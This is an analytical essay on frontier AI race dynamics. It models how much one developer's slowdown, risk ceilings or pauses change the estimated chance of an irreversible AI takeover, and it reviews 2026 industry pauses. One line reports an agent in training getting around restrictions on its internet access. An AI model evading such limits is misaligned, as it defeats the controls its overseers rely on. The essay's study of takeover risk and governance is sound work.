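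Suppose the risks are higher, so that each racer loses an extra 1.5 points. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 points and racing together is worth 0.5. An actor that expects its opponent to hold back should hold back too, because it gets 3 points instead of 2.5, but one that is certain its opponent will race should still race, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. Holding back is the better choice if the opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

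Trust and verification are much more useful in this game than in the original one, where racing was always the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries can influence one another's decisions through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Companies have fewer ways to do this, because they can't negotiate treaties and competition law may limit what they can agree on. But they can let outsiders verify what they are doing, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do.

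Other critics apply the argument to individual careers. An engineer who joins a safety-focused company, they say, may mostly help it build and sell stronger models, and the company's good reputation attracts idealistic people who would otherwise have stayed away. Defenders answer that safety researchers inside the company can influence their colleagues, keep track of what is happening and blow the whistle if necessary. Both arguments can be right, but someone who tests models for deception has a better case for joining than someone who makes training cheaper.

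### If we don't build it, someone else will

Developers answer these critics by asking what would happen if they stopped. Amodei says that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

The pooled ratio makes this reply look stronger than it is. If A closes down in the original example, leaving only B, the pooled ratio falls from 0.444 to 0.25. But the most capable system in the world then scores 80 instead of 100, and the total gap between capability and safety falls from 100 points to 60. Any developer whose ratio is above the pooled ratio can say that its departure would lower the pooled ratio, even if the world would be safer without it.

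The reply therefore depends on how much B would grow in A's absence. If B kept its ratio of 0.25, it would have to grow from 80 to 133 points of capability before the total gap returned to 100. It might grow that much by hiring A's staff and winning A's customers. But B would also have one fewer competitor to keep up with and nothing new from A to copy.

If distilling Claude has helped Chinese developers as much as Anthropic claims, they would progress more slowly without it, at least until they switched to another American model. The argument that rivals would reach the frontier without the leader gets weaker the more they depend on it.

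mtslive, in *America First*, proposes measuring this dependence by asking how much of each release from a developer outside America derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is high, a slowdown in the United States alone might be nearly as effective as a global one, and much faster to arrange. mtslive admits that this is speculation. The figure would be hard to obtain, but it would tell us more about the consequences of abstaining than another comparison of benchmark scores.

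Short of closing down, a developer could also stay a few months behind the frontier, keep its strongest models for research, or slow down together with its competitors. Amodei now favours slowing down together, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Even if it found out, its rivals might still be building, and Anthropic would have the same argument for continuing as it has today.

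## How much does one developer's caution change global risk?

If a careful developer slows down, its rivals may continue as before, slow down too, or take the chance to overtake it. Two of Gan's working papers, both from November 2026, calculate how much risk remains in such cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is about three competing developers, and *Agreements Have a Clock* is about a leading country and a follower.

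All of the inputs are judgments or assumptions rather than measurements. The most important ones come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post. It supposes that three companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. The forecasters offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to align. Gan adds further assumptions, such as how much the winner of the race earns. The comparisons between policies are therefore more informative than the percentages, though they too can change with the inputs.

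### How the model turns safety and capability into risk

Both papers follow a developer through those 18 months. The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, which at full speed get 45%, 50% and 5%. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Capability grows faster and faster because the developer keeps adding chips and its improving models help with the research. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

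Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. At any moment, the hazard is:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of the present capability in use, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise with capability. A year of safety research at the usual 5% adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at each later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If the hazard totals H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance means H is about 1.39.

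A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger of the models it already has. If it learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add risk. The net effect on risk therefore depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, acknowledges that nobody has measured this in units of hazard. Gan chooses a productivity value at which a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

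### One developer slows down and two keep racing

In the race, three identical developers each put half their computing power into capability research. Suppose that one of them cuts its share and the other two then choose whatever share suits them best. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares the result with a common rule that holds all three to the same share:

| Careful developer's research share | Rivals' response | Risk if it acts alone | Risk under a common rule | Share of the common rule's gain |
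|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the race) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If the three developers chose their pace together and considered only their own profits and survival, a share of 0.06% would suit them best.

Most of the fall in risk from 75% to 57% comes from the careful developer's own slowdown. Each developer contributes a third of the hazard, so one that almost stops removes nearly a third of it. If its rivals carried on as before, the risk would be about 61%. The other four points come from the rivals slowing down too. A developer that contributed only a tenth of the hazard could lower the risk at best to about 71% if nobody else reacted.

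A fall of 18 percentage points would still be a very large reduction for one company to achieve, but a common rule can lower the risk further while being much less strict. If the three developers accept a delay of at most a year, the best common rule allows 7.7% of computing power for capability research, and the risk is 47%.

### Why rivals slow down only a little

A rival weighs the danger it avoids by waiting another month against what it loses by arriving later. Gan assumes that the prize for winning is worth three times as much as the rest of a developer's business. When all three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each stands to lose 2 units in a catastrophe (1 for the business and 3 × 1/3 for the prize). Once one developer has almost stopped, the other two have nearly even odds of winning, and each stands to lose about 2.5 units.

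A month's head start shifts the odds more in a two-way contest than in a three-way one, which gives each rival a reason to hurry. But each rival also now has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a slightly stronger reason to wait. The careful developer therefore barely changes its rivals' calculation. The reduction in cumulative hazard that a rival requires before it accepts another month of delay falls only from 0.083 to about 0.075, still far more than it would require under a common rule.

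Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to slowing down. But in Gan's model, this depends on the value of a prize that nobody has won yet. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

The three developers in this model don't copy one another. If they did, the careful developer's decision might matter more, because its rivals would have less to copy. The model also leaves out the possibility that staff and customers might move to the rivals, a shift that would make the decision matter less.

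### Why racing developers give back part of a safety gain

Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive for all three developers. If they kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But another month of waiting now prevents less harm, while the prize is just as attractive, so they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power. The risk then falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the potential reduction is lost.

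Something similar happens if a regulator makes every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The developers stop serving customers and put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. Gan expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to have the same limitation.

This is a reason to combine safety research with limits on speed rather than a good argument against the research, because most of its benefit remains even when every developer races.

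### When the leader gets safer and the world doesn't

One developer's caution could matter more if that developer were clearly ahead. Gan models this case with two countries, each treated as a single developer. The follower starts six months behind, gets most of its early progress by copying the leader, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at full speed. It never chooses to slow down. Gan also assumes that the danger ends for both countries as soon as either finishes, perhaps because the winner can use its AI to protect everyone.

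The leader can follow several policies. A risk ceiling caps its hazard each month, so when its AI becomes too dangerous it slows down just enough to stay under the cap and moves the spare computing power into safety research. Another rule lets it use only older models to help with AI research; the AI Futures Project suggests models at least nine months old. The leader can also pause capability research for a year, or limit it permanently:

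| Leader's policy | Leader causes a catastrophe | Follower causes a catastrophe | Global risk | Global risk if finishing first doesn't end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models in research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
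| 5% capability research, 25% safety research | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |

If there were no follower, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. A regulator who looked only at the leader would approve of both. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises global risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule about older models raises it to 87%.

Both rules slow the leader mainly in the later stages, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. A racing leader gets through the second half of the capability scale in three months, while a leader under the ceiling takes much longer. During that time, the follower reaches the same dangerous levels by copying, with at most half the safety knowledge and no ceiling of its own. The leader is less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the follower's chance of causing one rises from 13% to 47%.

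The pause does better because it comes at the start, when the leader's models are least dangerous. A follower that catches up then has reached only modest capability. During the year-long pause, the leader puts 55% of its computing power into safety research. It also keeps adding chips, so it restarts with four times the computing power it had before and pulls ahead again. The timing is tight, because the follower catches up after almost exactly 12 months.

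If the leader spends the year using all its computing power to serve customers, global risk is 71% instead of 29%.

The AI Futures Project favours nearly the opposite timing. It prefers a well-run risk ceiling partly because the ceiling slows development late, when stronger AI systems can help with alignment and governance. Gan leaves this benefit out of the calculations by assuming that the leader learns as much from a month of safety research at the beginning as at the end, so it is too early to conclude that ceilings backfire. But the AI Futures Project concedes that more time at lower capability may be better if competitors can easily steal or distil the leader's models, and in Gan's calculations the follower copies the leader very easily.

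Extra caution can also raise global risk. If a leader permanently puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety, global risk is 41%. If it cuts capability research to 0.85%, the lowest share that keeps it ahead, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 11% to 4%, but the follower's rises from 31% to 64%. At the 0.06% share that gave the three developers a risk of only 6%, the follower would overtake the leader after about 14 months.

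### What a joint pause adds

If both countries pause for 12 months, global risk is 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. In the three-developer case, by contrast, one developer acting alone achieved about a quarter of the common rule's gain. The leading country's decision matters much more than that of one developer among three equals, because the leader causes most of the risk in the race and the follower depends on it for most of its progress. No American company had such a lead over the others in early 2026.

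A joint pause becomes much more valuable after the first year, because the leader can't keep pausing alone without losing its lead. If both countries pause for 24 months, global risk falls to 7%.

A long pause is harder to enforce, however. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to catch the frozen leader, but one that started two years later would take less than six. The countries would need more and more inspections to discover cheating in time. In Gan's example, these inspections cost more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation can last about 25 months. Gan chose the inspection costs and the value of cooperation for illustration, so these durations are not forecasts.

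### Does finishing first end the danger?

Much of this depends on the assumption that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe. If it doesn't, the follower still builds the same dangerous systems after the leader finishes, and the risk is 99% in the race, 99% under the ceiling, and 97% under the rule about older models. These policies therefore increase global risk only if the leader's victory would otherwise have stopped the follower in time.

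The assumption matters just as much for the pause. With the pause, global risk is 29% if the assumption holds and 94% if it doesn't, because the follower's AI then gets no benefit from the leader's safety knowledge.

The follower can change this by adopting the leader's safety work. If it adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after the pause falls from 94% to 47%. In a full-speed race, the risk stays at 94% even with the same adoption, because the leader has produced much less safety knowledge to adopt. Neither the pause nor the adoption reduces the risk much on its own.

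That is the best argument in these papers for sharing safety research with rivals. A leader that expects winning to end the danger may see little reason to help its rivals with safety, but if winning doesn't end it, the leader's own caution will have accomplished very little.

### How the results change with the inputs

Many people would consider 75% much too high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* repeats the three-developer calculation with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In that case, a rule common to all three developers reduces the risk to 3.8%.

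Gan gives no figure for one developer acting alone in this case. If one developer followed the rule and the other two carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 18.5%, a reduction 31% as large as the common rule's. On the same assumption, the developer would achieve only 20% of the common rule's gain in the 75% case. One developer's caution achieves a larger share of the gain when the total risk is lower, because removing a third of the hazard doesn't help much if the other two thirds will probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

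The calculation doesn't work at much lower levels of risk. Below about 12%, the developers would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize for speed, so Gan can't fit the model to a race in which that share is 50%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, which would presumably be riskier, but someone who thinks even such a race carries a 10% risk can learn little from these results.

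The risk in the race also depends on how much a head start improves a developer's odds. It is 75% under Gan's assumption, 49% if a head start helps half as much, and 81% if it helps twice as much. Gan chose the value that makes developers put half their computing power into capability research, so the model can't be evidence that they would race that hard.

A slower transition has little effect on the three-developer comparison. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the risk under a common rule is 4% instead of 6%. But the leading country's pause becomes less effective. Even if it starts at the best time, almost 15 months into the period, global risk is 49%, compared with 87% in the race.

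### When two firms hold back

Each of Gan's three developers chooses one speed for the whole period, so none of them can reward a rival's restraint by going slower itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can do this because they can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady fraction, g, of the firms' top speed, and the firms face no danger as long as they don't get ahead of it.

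A firm's profits grow at a rate α (alpha) when it advances at top speed and shrink at a rate β (beta) when its rival does. If both firms slow down to the speed of safety, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, which is more because its rival is still advancing. What the firms do depends on how the hazard of racing compares with these two costs:

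- If the hazard is lower than the cost of slowing down together, the firms race, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If the hazard is between the two costs, either racing or a joint slowdown can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If the hazard is higher than the cost of slowing down alone, a joint slowdown can last but permanent racing can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

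For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and g be 0.5, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader slightly ahead of its rival in two cases, both with a hazard of 0.9. If the leader expects the rival to hold back once it has caught up, slowing down is worthwhile. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so it races.

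One developer's caution might achieve almost nothing, or it might help bring about a lasting slowdown. Quietly doing less research won't be enough if a rival expects to race anyway. The developer also has to convince the rival that it will keep holding back as long as the rival does, and that it will race again if the rival doesn't.

Fudenberg and Koh are also more hopeful than Gan about progress in safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two costs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to make the firms hold back. In Gan's model, better safety research makes developers speed up. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms have a completely safe speed, and faster progress in safety raises it, so they give up less by keeping to it. Gan's developers face some danger at any speed. Real companies don't know where the safe speed is, or whether there is one, so this restraint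 is harder to achieve in practice than in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

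Other companies kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The companies that had paused also released models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI began to offer GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. But Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

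These dates don't show that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Companies work on a model for months before they release it, so most of these models would probably have appeared anyway. There is also no good reason to think that Meta was responding to anyone else's caution. To find out how rivals reacted, an investigator would need to compare their training plans, testing periods and intended release dates from before and after they learned of a pause, and only the companies have those records.

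The pauses are also a weak test of Gan's results. The companies were trying to contain accidents, not slow the whole industry, and most of the pauses lasted only weeks. Two weeks is a twelfth of a six-month lead, and neither company led the other by that much. But the pauses show that a company will sometimes stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals, at least when its own systems have just done something alarming.

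### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and the number later reached 1,386. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". If Gan is even roughly right about how little one of several equal developers can achieve alone, the signatories were right to address a government.

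OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single company. This is reasonable but also convenient for OpenAI, because it gives the company an excuse to keep racing until governments act. Gan's results don't support that excuse, since the risk still falls from 75% to 57% when one developer nearly stops.

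The AI Futures Project would start with American rules and extend them to other countries later. It thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with very little preparation. It argues that Chinese companies would then slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Gan's two-country model includes this effect, since the follower copies less when the leader advances less. Global risk in that model still ranges from 29% to 97%, depending on when the rule slows the leader and whether the leader spends the extra time on safety.
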